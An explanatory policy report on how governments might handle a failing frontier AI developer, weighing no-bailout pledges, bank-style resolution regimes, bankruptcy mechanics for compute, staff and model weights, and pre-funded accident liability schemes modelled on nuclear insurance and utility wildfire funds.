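Even so, a ban can make rescues rarer. Officials have to ask Congress in public to allow a rescue, which takes time and attracts opposition, and lenders cannot be sure Congress will agree. In the example, a ban works if officials mind the delay and political trouble more than the extra $70 billion that refusing a rescue would cost the public.

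### The no-bailout resolutions

On 29 October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against bailouts with eleven colleagues. Under the resolution (Casar, 2026), the House would oppose any rescue of insolvent AI companies, or of financial firms that get into trouble by lending to them, including through emergency loans under section 13(3), the Exchange Stabilization Fund, share purchases and debt guarantees. AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. Federal money would pay for jobs, unemployment insurance and housing assistance, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026).

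Senator Adam Schiff followed on 19 November with a Wall Street Journal article called "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". When he announced the article, Schiff (2026) wrote that "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout". Four days later, Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that he would introduce a Senate resolution after the Thanksgiving break.

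As of early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on such a resolution, and Schiff does not appear to have introduced his. The House measure is a non-binding statement of opinion and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Casar could reintroduce the resolution with a good chance of passing it.

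Even if a resolution against a rescue passed, it would not bind anyone, including the legislators who voted for it. In September 2008 the House rejected the $700 billion financial rescue by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones index fell 7% that day, and the House approved a revised version four days later.

A promise not to rescue might still have some effect if senators made it in a recorded vote. Because the Federal Reserve can no longer lend to a single failing company, a large rescue of one developer would probably need a new law, and 41 senators are usually enough to block one. If more than 41 voted against a bailout in advance, lenders would have some reason to doubt that one would pass. A senator who later changed sides would also face awkward questions. Common Dreams reported that Jeff Hauser, who runs a watchdog called the Revolving Door Project, wanted lawmakers to go on the record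 for this purpose when technology shares plunged on 20 November.

Promising to support workers may do more to prevent a rescue than promising to refuse one. If unemployment insurance and other help are ready before a crash, refusing a rescue does less harm, so officials are more likely to go through with it.

The House text also has two weaknesses. It rules out rescues of insolvent companies, but a company that wants public money will nearly always claim to be solvent and only short of cash. Sherer notes that executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman kept claiming this until their firms collapsed, and even afterwards. The text also gives priority to people with pensions and retirement funds in any bankruptcy. Pension funds invest in the private credit that pays for data centres, so a government that made up their losses would be rescuing some of the developers' lenders.

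Both parties have promised not to bail out AI developers, but they did so when no developer needed help. On the Republican side, a Townhall columnist urged the party to support the House resolution, and the White House had already ruled out a bailout in 2025.

### The case for keeping the power to rescue

An unbreakable refusal could be disastrous if a failure turned out much worse than expected. Suppose one failure in twenty would cost the public $3 trillion, because payment systems or hospitals had come to depend on the developer, and the rest would cost $120 billion as before. The average failure would then cost $264 billion, so even with a 4% chance of failure, always refusing would cost the public an average of $10.6 billion a year, compared with $6 billion for always rescuing.

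A government that rescued companies only in the worst cases would pay about $4.7 billion, as long as the prospect of rescue did not make lenders careless. But every company asking for help would claim that its case was one of the worst, and officials would have only a few days to check.

A developer with a sound business could also run out of cash. If its suppliers feared it would fail and all demanded large deposits at once, they could cause it to fail. A public loan against good collateral might prevent this at little or no cost to taxpayers, and central banks have lent to banks on this principle since the nineteenth century. Lending to an AI developer this way would be harder, because many of the chips it uses belong to others and its models could lose their value within months.

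Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* quotes Sam Altman's prediction that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". The prediction is hard to dispute for catastrophes, because a government facing a long blackout would pay to end it whatever it had promised. But an insurer collects premiums and can insist on precautions. Developers pay the government no premium for this cover, so Altman's remark is a better argument for charging them in advance than for leaving the arrangement as it is.

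A government can keep the power to intervene without protecting investors. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership if the two companies fail financially. Penn Central is a partial precedent. The railroad went bankrupt, and Congress then set up Amtrak to run passenger trains with public money. A government could similarly buy a bankrupt developer's models and computing contracts at market price, and the developer's shareholders and lenders would still take their losses. A ban on all public money for failing developers might also prevent such a purchase.

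Congress could instead forbid payments to a developer's shareholders and existing lenders while allowing public money to keep essential services running. Officials would find that promise easier to keep than a promise to refuse all aid, because they could protect hospitals and banks without breaking it. They would still face pressure to break it if the lenders' losses threatened the financial system.

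## Letting a developer go bankrupt while its services continue

Resolution is a legal procedure that lets a firm fail, puts the losses on its owners and lenders, and keeps its essential services running. In the earlier example, officials would refuse a $50 billion rescue if resolution cut the cost of a failure from $120 billion to $45 billion.

Whether it could cut the cost that far depends on what causes the $120 billion of damage. If $75 billion came from hospitals, banks and other users losing a service they rely on, and $45 billion from struggling suppliers, lost jobs and tighter credit, keeping the service running would leave only the $45 billion. If the two amounts were reversed, an orderly failure would still cost $75 billion and officials would still prefer a rescue.

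### How resolution works for a bank

Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a bank, because depositors can withdraw their money within hours. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments therefore made large banks write plans for their own failure, often called living wills. A plan lists the services that outsiders depend on and the staff, contracts and computers behind each one, and explains how to separate them from the rest of the bank. US regulators can reject an unrealistic plan and impose stricter requirements until the bank fixes it.

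The largest banks also have to issue debt designated to absorb losses. Writing down this debt or turning it into shares is called a bail-in. For example, a bank might have $500 billion of assets, funded by $460 billion of deposits, $20 billion of designated bonds and $20 billion from shareholders. If it loses $30 billion, the authorities cancel the old shares, write off $10 billion of the bonds and turn the other $10 billion into new shares. The bank now has $470 billion of assets and $460 billion of deposits, and its former bondholders own it. They knew about this risk when they bought the bonds and charged more interest for it.

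When a bank is about to fail, an authority takes control, usually over a weekend. In the United States, this is normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaces the managers and can stop most business partners from cancelling contracts just because it has taken over. If it cannot find a buyer at once, it moves the deposits and useful assets into a temporary company, called a bridge bank, and leaves shareholders and bondholders with claims on whatever remains. The bridge bank opens on Monday, and the FDIC has two years, or up to five with extensions, to sell it or close it.

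### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was poorly prepared for this procedure. It filed its first failure plan in December 2022, and no rule required a bank of its size to issue bail-in debt. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023. By the next day, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more.

The FDIC opened a bridge bank the following Monday. Two weeks later First Citizens, another American bank, took over the deposits and bought $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. Shareholders in the failed bank's parent company lost nearly all of their investment, and investors holding about $3.3 billion of the parent's bonds had to file claims in a separate bankruptcy.

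The customers got all their money back, even though about 94% of deposits were above the insurance limit and their owners would normally have shared the losses. The FDIC estimated in November 2023 that protecting uninsured depositors here and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, cost $16.3 billion, which it would have to recover from other banks.

Officials were willing to impose losses on owners and bondholders, but not on creditors whose losses might have started a panic. If an AI developer failed, data-centre operators and their lenders might get the same protection as those creditors.

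### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a harder test because it had a failure plan, plenty of bail-in debt and a regulator, FINMA, with the power to use both. FINMA could have imposed losses on about 73 billion Swiss francs of bonds and handed the bank to its creditors. Instead, on 19 March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to buy it.

The state backed the merger by promising to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteeing up to 100 billion francs of emergency loans, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. By the end of March, Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion francs of emergency loans of all kinds, which it later repaid in full, finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026) reports. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it. Taxpayers lost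 nothing, although the risk they carried was very large.

Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs, but FINMA made the bank write off 16.5 billion francs of its AT1 bonds, a risky kind of debt meant to absorb losses before other bonds do. Investors usually expect shareholders to lose everything before these bondholders lose anything.

The Financial Stability Board concluded in October 2023 that the resolution plan for Credit Suisse would have been workable. Swiss officials had preferred the merger with UBS partly because they feared that a bail-in would frighten global markets. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in December 2024 mainly blamed Credit Suisse's managers, criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements, and credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis. The episode weakens the case for relying on resolution, because a government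 that had the tools it needed still thought a merger was safer.

In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order to write off the bonds, as the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains. The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a specified event. The court found that this event had not happened, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's emergency support had addressed a shortage of cash without adding to the bank's capital. The court also found that no law authorised the order, and that an emergency provision the government had adopted on the day of the order was unconstitutional.

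The ruling has not given the bondholders their money back. The court has yet to decide whether to reverse the write-off, and Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) notes that it is unclear who would pay any compensation. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reports that FINMA and UBS appealed, and that a US appeals court rejected a related lawsuit in July 2026 because Switzerland had immunity. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the Swiss appeal was still pending in late October.

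Switzerland has since tried to clarify its rules. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that new provisions define FINMA's powers and rank these bondholders ahead of shareholders.

Bail-in debt for an AI developer would need a trigger that avoids the same dispute. A developer could run out of cash while investors still valued its shares at many billions of dollars, so a trigger based only on its assets and debts might take effect too late. The contract would also need to cover a shortage of cash, for example by converting the bonds once the developer had less than three months' essential costs in cash.

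Anthropic also has little debt to convert, because it has promised most of its future payments to suppliers. An authority can convert a bond over a weekend because everyone knows how much the holder is owed. But a supplier's claim for a broken contract depends on what new tenants will pay, and a court could take months to work that out.

### How Britain kept Bulb's customers supplied

In some ways, an energy supplier is more like an AI developer than a bank is, because its customers mainly need the service to continue. Bulb, which had about 1.5 million British customers, failed in November 2021 after gas prices soared. Power Technology reports that the energy regulator had prevented Bulb from passing on its rising costs.

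When smaller suppliers failed that year, the regulator moved their customers to rivals. Bulb was too large for that, so a court put it into a special administration regime that Parliament had created a decade earlier. The administrators had to keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost, and this duty came before the creditors' interests. The government lent them the money to buy energy.

Octopus, a rival supplier, bought Bulb's business in December 2022. It paid £113 million for the customers, who moved to a new company free of Bulb's debts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). Bulb's 650 employees also moved to Octopus.

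Estimates of the public cost fell sharply. The National Audit Office reported that the government's official forecaster expected a gross cost of £6.5 billion in November 2022, but by the end of January 2023 the administrators expected £3.02 billion, mainly because energy prices had fallen. Octopus repaid about £3 billion in 2024. Utility Week reports that the administrators then expected a shortfall of about £6.1 million, so the government would recover more than 99% of what it was owed.

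Octopus's final payment led to claims that the government had made a £1.5 billion profit, according to Stone's *Octopus wraps up Bulb acquisition with £3bn payment to government*. But Utility Week put the gain at about £1.3 billion and explained that the government was using it to cover the costs of the administration, so on that account the public roughly broke even.

The government was lucky that prices fell. According to the UK Parliament, it planned to recover any shortfall from energy customers. If Octopus had repaid none of the £6.5 billion, each British household could have paid about £230.

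British Steel shows what can happen without such a regime. In April 2025 its owner was considering closing the country's last two blast furnaces, and Parliament passed an emergency law to keep them running. The government had spent £377 million by the end of January 2026 and was still spending about £1.3 million a day, according to the National Audit Office's *Government spends £377 million in 9 months* (2026). The government had set no budget or end date. Bulb had the advantage that a rival wanted its customers, but its administrators also had a clear legal route to a sale.

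### Nobody can take over a failing AI developer in this way

No American authority has these powers over an AI developer. The FDIC can sometimes resolve a large company that is not a bank, but only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from finance. The European Union's resolution rules also apply only to financial firms. Britain has special regimes for energy, water and rail companies, among others, but not for AI developers.

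If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, it would probably enter Chapter 11. Its managers would normally stay in charge, and the judge's main job would be to protect the creditors. The creditors would prefer a buyer who offered $12 billion and planned to close the service over one who offered $10 billion and planned to keep it open. Bulb's administrators had a legal duty to put its customers first, but nobody in a Chapter 11 case would have that duty to the service's users.

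A government could still ask the judge to delay a closure, or it could pay the difference between the two bids. Paying $2 billion to keep essential services open would be much cheaper than a $50 billion rescue. But the government would need legal authority to spend the money and would have to act within days.

### Who pays for the computing

A failing developer may not need public money to keep its existing models running, because much of its spending goes toward building the next model, and it can stop that work. The figures below, in billions of dollars a month, are for an invented developer.

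| | Before bankruptcy | After it stops training | If half its sales also disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Computing for customers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Essential staff, security and safety | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training and other work | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing it does not need | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −1.9 | +1.6 | +0.1 |

The developer can reject contracts for computing it doesn't need, so the service survives partly at the suppliers' expense. The last column assumes the developer cannot cut its computing as customers leave, so the real result could be better.

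A developer that sells its service for less than it costs to run would need financial help or higher prices. If computing for customers cost $3.3 billion a month instead of $1.2 billion, the developer would lose $500 million a month even after it stopped training models. Raising prices by 17% would cover the loss if no customers left. Bulb couldn't raise its prices enough because the regulator capped them, but no regulator caps the price of an AI model. Covering the loss for six months instead would cost the government $3 billion.

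The first few weeks are the most dangerous, because customers may delay payment while suppliers demand cash in advance. A company in Chapter 11 can borrow money by giving the lender priority over older debts, but a lender will also want collateral, and a developer may have little to offer. A failure plan could deal with this by requiring the developer to file for bankruptcy while it still has enough cash to cover three months of essential costs, or $4.2 billion in the example.

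Cloud providers generally cannot cut off a bankrupt developer over debts from before the bankruptcy. American law also overrides most contract terms that would end an agreement just because one side went bankrupt. The provider has to keep supplying the developer while the developer decides whether to keep the contract, but can insist on payment for new services. If the developer cannot pay, the provider can ask the judge for permission to stop.

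The developer has a little more time if its chips are leased. Unless the judge decides otherwise, it has 60 days before it must start making its lease payments on schedule. The owner can ask for protection sooner if the chips are losing value.

These rules help much less if the data-centre operator fails too. The operator could then reject its contract with the developer, leaving the developer with a claim for damages and nowhere to run the model. A tenant can usually stay in a building after its landlord rejects the lease, but a company that buys cloud services has no such right. A useful failure plan would therefore need backup computing at a second provider that does not depend on the same lenders.

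Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's models on their own cloud platforms, so they may be able to keep serving customers while Anthropic goes through bankruptcy. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. If a bankrupt company rejects a licence to its intellectual property, American law lets the licence holder keep using the property as it was when the bankruptcy began. This rule probably would not help a hospital that only sends questions to a developer's computers, because the hospital has bought a service.

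### Whether the staff will stay

The FDIC offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. A bankrupt AI developer might have to offer its employees much more, because their shares would be nearly worthless and rivals would be eager to hire them. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

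Keeping an existing model running takes far fewer people than developing a new one. If a developer needed 500 engineers and security specialists to stay for six months, paying each a $1 million bonus would cost $500 million, which is small compared with the damage from a sudden shutdown. Bankruptcy law tightly restricts retention bonuses for executives, but a judge can approve them more easily for other staff.

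A failure plan should name these jobs in advance, and perhaps set aside money for the bonuses. It should also ensure that no critical system depends on one or two people, since nobody can force an employee to stay.

### Who can buy the model

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A bankruptcy judge could approve the sale of the weights to a rival, an investment firm or a foreign company. The judge might allow the developer to sell copies to several buyers, which could raise more money but would make the weights harder to protect from theft and misuse.

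The US president can block a foreign purchase that threatens national security, even in a bankruptcy. In 2013 the government let the Chinese company Wanxiang buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker that had received federal grants, while an American buyer took A123's military business. A similar split might work for an AI developer, but selling a foreign buyer only a civilian version of a model would not protect national security if the buyer could easily remove its safeguards.

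The US government has no comparable general power to reject an American buyer on the grounds that the buyer would be careless. Competition authorities can challenge a sale to a rival, but their first review of a bankruptcy sale normally lasts only 15 days. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block British as well as foreign buyers if they find a risk to national security.

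A buyer may also be unable to acquire some of the assets it wants. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* lists data rights, privacy law and unresolved questions about intellectual property as obstacles in AI bankruptcies. A licence to use a publisher's articles might not transfer to a new owner without the publisher's consent, and users may have shared private information under promises that limit its sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states sued over the sale of its customers' data. A non-profit led by 23andMe's founder bought the business and promised to honour the company's privacy policies. The dispute took months, which would be a long time for a bank or hospital to wait to learn whether its AI service would continue.

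### Whether safety duties survive

A bankrupt company must still obey laws that protect the public. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but governments can continue to enforce safety rules. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon property contaminated with toxic waste if doing so would violate state safety laws. A court might extend this reasoning to a trustee who wanted to stop guarding dangerous model weights, but only if a law required someone to guard them.

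A developer's voluntary promises are weaker, because a buyer of the weights does not automatically have to follow the developer's safety policy or keep its testing team. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not settle what should happen to them afterwards.

Even a legal duty may not follow the model to its new owner. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. An investment firm that bought the weights and only ran the model might argue that the act did not apply to it. That argument would be much weaker if the firm bought the whole reorganised company.

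Promises to a regulator may not survive a bankruptcy sale. California's attorney general secured commitments on safety and charitable assets when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He could ask a judge to make a buyer accept similar terms, but he might have to fight for them because bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take assets free of the seller's obligations.

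Sometimes the service should not continue. If a developer fails because its newest model has helped criminals shut down a power grid, keeping that model available could lead to more attacks. The essential service might have to run on an older model or a rival's. A safety authority would need the power to overrule anyone who wanted to keep the dangerous model running for its revenue.

### How quickly customers could leave

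A small software company can often switch to another model within days. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its models for Windsurf, a maker of coding software. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice, but it stayed in business by finding capacity elsewhere and steering users towards other models. But a bank that uses a model to approve payments has to test any replacement much more thoroughly.

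Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Sixty days is also a reasonable minimum for a temporary company to keep a failed developer's service running, though a hospital or bank may need six months.

If all the failed developer's customers left at once, they could also overwhelm the remaining developers. Suppose the failed developer served 30% of the market and its rivals each had enough spare computing to increase output by 15%. The rivals could take on only about a third of its customers. The rest would have to wait until the rivals took over the failed developer's chips, so the temporary company would need to move its customers in stages, starting with those that provide essential services.

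### Rules for the suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators have already dealt with part of this problem. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports an important function. Their contracts must give them enough time to move and guarantee that they can recover their data if the supplier becomes insolvent.

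DORA also lets European supervisors designate suppliers as critical, inspect them and recommend changes. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if the supervisors added a developer to the list, they could not take control of it, lend it money or create a temporary company.

Britain's rules come closer to requiring a failure plan. A critical supplier to the financial sector must prepare for the end of its service, including an orderly transfer to another provider where possible. But the rules apply only to suppliers the Treasury has designated, and by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, it had designated none. Like DORA, they give no one the power to run a failed supplier.

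Either set of rules would help the fraud-screening bank in the earlier example, because the bank would already have tested a replacement. Both sets cover only finance, so they would not help a hospital.

### What a law for AI developers would need

No law yet requires AI developers to plan for their own bankruptcy, and no bill that would let an authority take over a failing developer appears to be before Congress. Proposed federal rules for frontier AI have focused on safety. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier systems and identify new risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants developers to send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and to report important changes within four business days.

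Congress could use the same kind of reporting for failure plans. Each quarter, a developer would tell the government which essential services relied on it, what they would cost to run for six months, and where it had backup computing. A sharp fall in its cash would count as an important change. The reporting would be fairly cheap and would apply most naturally to the "Systemically Important AI Institutions" that Mehta proposes.

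A plan could still fail without an authority to carry it out, so Congress would also have to choose an administrator, let it keep essential services running for a limited time even if creditors objected, and provide a loan that ranked ahead of their claims. In the example where the service lost $500 million a month, a $3 billion loan would cover six months. If the business then sold for $10 billion, the government would be repaid before the creditors received anything.

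The government could start by changing its own contracts, which would not require a new law. It could require a developer to store an encrypted copy of its model with a trusted third party, reserve computing capacity to run it, and give the government the right to use it if the developer failed. A bank or hospital could bargain for similar terms, but a developer might refuse to hand over its most valuable asset for a contract worth a few million dollars a year.

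## Making developers set money aside for losses in advance

A bankruptcy court can pay victims only from what a failed developer has left. Several proposals would therefore make developers provide money for losses before an accident.

### What makes a promise to pay believable

Victims can rely on a developer's promise to pay if they could still collect after the developer had gone bankrupt or changed its mind. For that, five things have to be true:

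- the money already exists, as savings or insurance
- somebody other than the developer holds it
- the developer's other creditors cannot take it
- the developer cannot take it back
- there is enough of it.

Suppose a developer has promised $20 billion to the victims of an accident, owes its suppliers $200 billion, and goes bankrupt with $30 billion in cash. If the promised money is in the developer's own bank account, the victims and suppliers share the $30 billion at about 14 cents on the dollar, and the victims collect $2.7 billion. If the developer put $20 billion into a trust for victims years earlier, they collect all of it, and the suppliers recover 5 cents on the dollar from the remaining $10 billion. Suppliers who foresee this will ask for larger deposits or higher prices, which is part of the cost of making the promise believable.

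The developer has to create the trust early. A bankruptcy court can reverse many payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy that favoured some creditors over others, so it might undo a trust set up after an accident.

A bare pledge fails the first four tests, and whether it passes the fifth depends on how much money is left. Anthropic has already revised a different kind of promise, a 2023 commitment in its safety policy to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

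That argument may be right, and Anthropic announced the change openly, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the original promise. A pledge to compensate victims would be hardest to keep just after an accident, when the developer most needed its cash. The developer could sign a contract letting a government sue to enforce the pledge, but that would give the government only another unsecured claim.

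### How American nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main model for schemes that would make AI developers pay in advance. It covers harm to the public from nuclear accidents through private insurance and a requirement that every reactor owner contribute. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
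|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | the insurers of the site | $500m |
| Retrospective premiums | the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, $158m per reactor | $15.0bn |
| 5% surcharge | the same owners, $7.9m per reactor | about $0.75bn |
| Losses above about $16.3bn | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

The owner of each site buys the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The $500 million is the most the policy will pay over its lifetime, according to American Nuclear Insurers.

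The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which owners owe only after one of them has an accident. The owner of a reactor in Arizona would have to help pay for an accident in Pennsylvania. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the layer raises at most $2.3 billion annually and takes almost seven years to pay out in full. In the first year, victims could collect no more than about $2.8 billion from both layers. Once payments exceed 15% of the money available, a federal court has to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

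Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. Victims therefore do not have to prove that the owner was careless or work out which supplier made a faulty part.

The private insurance passes the first four tests of a believable promise. Owners cannot cancel their legal duty to pay the retrospective premiums, but they still hold most of the money themselves. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the growing number of plants owned by limited liability companies. If such a company had no money, its parent would not automatically have to pay. The regulator asks owners to show every year that they could pay one annual instalment, which is much easier than showing they could pay seven.

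Nobody has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The costliest accident so far was at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers had $140 million available, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million.

### An industry made to share losses, or a subsidy

Supporters of the act say it pays victims faster than ordinary law would, and with money that might not otherwise be available. If a plant whose owner had $1 billion caused a $10 billion accident, victims might recover only a tenth of their losses without the act, but could recover everything under it, though some of the money would take several years to arrive.

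Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for the full damage from the worst accidents. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a single American reactor caused $90 billion of damage, the industry would pay $16.3 billion and Congress or the victims would have to cover the other $73.7 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe $47.8 billion for a similar accident, about half the damage.

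The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of a $90 billion accident, the uncovered $73.7 billion costs an average of about $740,000 per reactor per year, which is less than the average premium for a one-reactor site. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average cost is $7.4 million, or nearly seven times the premium.

This calculation overstates how much the cap itself saves an owner who could not have paid $90 billion anyway. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a cap can make a company that could not pay full damages more accountable, if the law sets the cap well above the company's wealth and requires insurance up to that amount. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would do little to make AI developers more careful and would mainly make them scale back their activity.

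Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the nuclear scheme has brought the government a small net revenue. But this is weak evidence against the critics, since an insurer that undercharges for rare disasters also makes money until one happens.

### Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon and the Eaton fire

Japanese law set no limit on what the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owed for the Fukushima accident. But it required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site (about $1.5 billion at the time), less than 2% of the eventual damage. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state had to provide even that money.

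The government kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy, where its bondholders would have ranked ahead of the victims. It created a public body in 2011 to finance the compensation, and a year later that body bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares for ¥1 trillion. By late 2023 the government had raised the limit on the body's financing to ¥15.4 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies are supposed to repay the money over decades, partly through their customers' electricity bills, while the state pays the interest. Although TEPCO had unlimited liability, the state still rescued its lenders. TEPCO's shares lost about 90% of their value, but its bondholders got all their money back.

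BP, by contrast, later estimated that the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* blowout in the Gulf of Mexico had cost it about $65 billion in total. At the time of the blowout, federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs.

BP waived the cap, which might not have protected it anyway because it did not apply to gross negligence or breaches of federal safety rules. Under pressure from President Obama, BP also agreed to pay $20 billion into a trust over three and a half years, with some of its American assets as security. An independent administrator decided the first claims. BP suspended its dividend and sold assets to raise money, and it kept earning from wells elsewhere while the government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf for about five months. It also had a valuable American business to protect. Taxpayers still bore part of the cost,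 because BP expected the spill costs it recorded in 2010 to lower its taxes by about $10 billion.

After wildfire claims drove the utility PG&E into bankruptcy in 2019, California created a fund of about $21 billion to help cover future claims. The shareholders of three utilities provide about half of the money and electricity customers provide the other half. Some of it will arrive over 10 to 15 years. A utility whose equipment starts a fire generally covers the first $1 billion of claims, mostly through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. If regulators find that the utility acted unreasonably, it has to reimburse the fund, but the law usually caps that repayment.

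In January 2025 the Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles. Officials warned that if Southern California Edison's equipment had started it, the claims could exhaust the fund. That September the state legislature agreed to add $18 billion, again half from shareholders and half from customers.

| | Legal limit on liability | Money arranged beforehand | Who pays |
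|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | none | about $1.5bn | the state at first, then TEPCO, other nuclear companies and their customers |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | $75m plus the clean-up | little compared with the cost | BP, with some help from taxpayers |
| Eaton fire | none, but repayments to the fund are usually capped | about $21bn, some of it not yet collected | the utility's insurance, then shareholders and customers through the fund |

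The legal limit on liability mattered less than who had money after the accident. BP could pay because it was rich and most of its business did not depend on the Gulf. TEPCO could not pay, and Japan needed its electricity. California's fund gives fire victims more protection than TEPCO's victims had, but its planners had not allowed for such a large fire so soon. Among frontier developers, Google DeepMind is the most like BP because its parent, Alphabet, has other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have none to draw on.

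### Compulsory insurance from a company the developers own

Cristian Trout wants to require a few frontier developers to carry insurance against specified catastrophes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he suggests cover of about $2 billion or more for each developer. The policies could not contain the usual exclusions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm or for the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement by using a captive, which is an insurer it owns, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.

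Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much. They told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, and he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that belongs to its customers and returns any surplus to them. If they refused, the government could force insurers to offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more.

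At an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A larger policy might cost more per dollar of cover, but the leading developers could easily afford it.

The policy would cover only 2% of a $100 billion accident. Trout accepts that pooling is not very effective for such rare and severe losses. He expects the main benefit to come from prevention, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake has a strong reason to inspect developers and insist on safeguards. He contrasts this with requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of general cover. Insurers would compete to sell such policies, would probably exclude catastrophes where they could, and would have little reason to study them.

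His main evidence comes from nuclear plants, which have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must also join an industry body that inspects plants. In one case, a utility did not act on that body's warnings, so the body took them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, although stricter public regulation after Three Mile Island also contributed.

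AI developers may find it harder to police one another than nuclear plant owners did. Most American nuclear plants were owned by local monopolies when the inspection body began work in 1979, so the owners lost little by sharing what they knew. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from one would see the other's secrets. Competing large American law firms insure each other, but they do not have to show each other unreleased products.

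In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes making developers strictly liable and protecting everyone else in the supply chain from being sued. If a bank's AI agent caused a disaster, victims would claim against the developer, not the bank. This would spare insurers from covering the same accident several times, but it could make the bank less careful unless the developer could recover some of the money from the bank.

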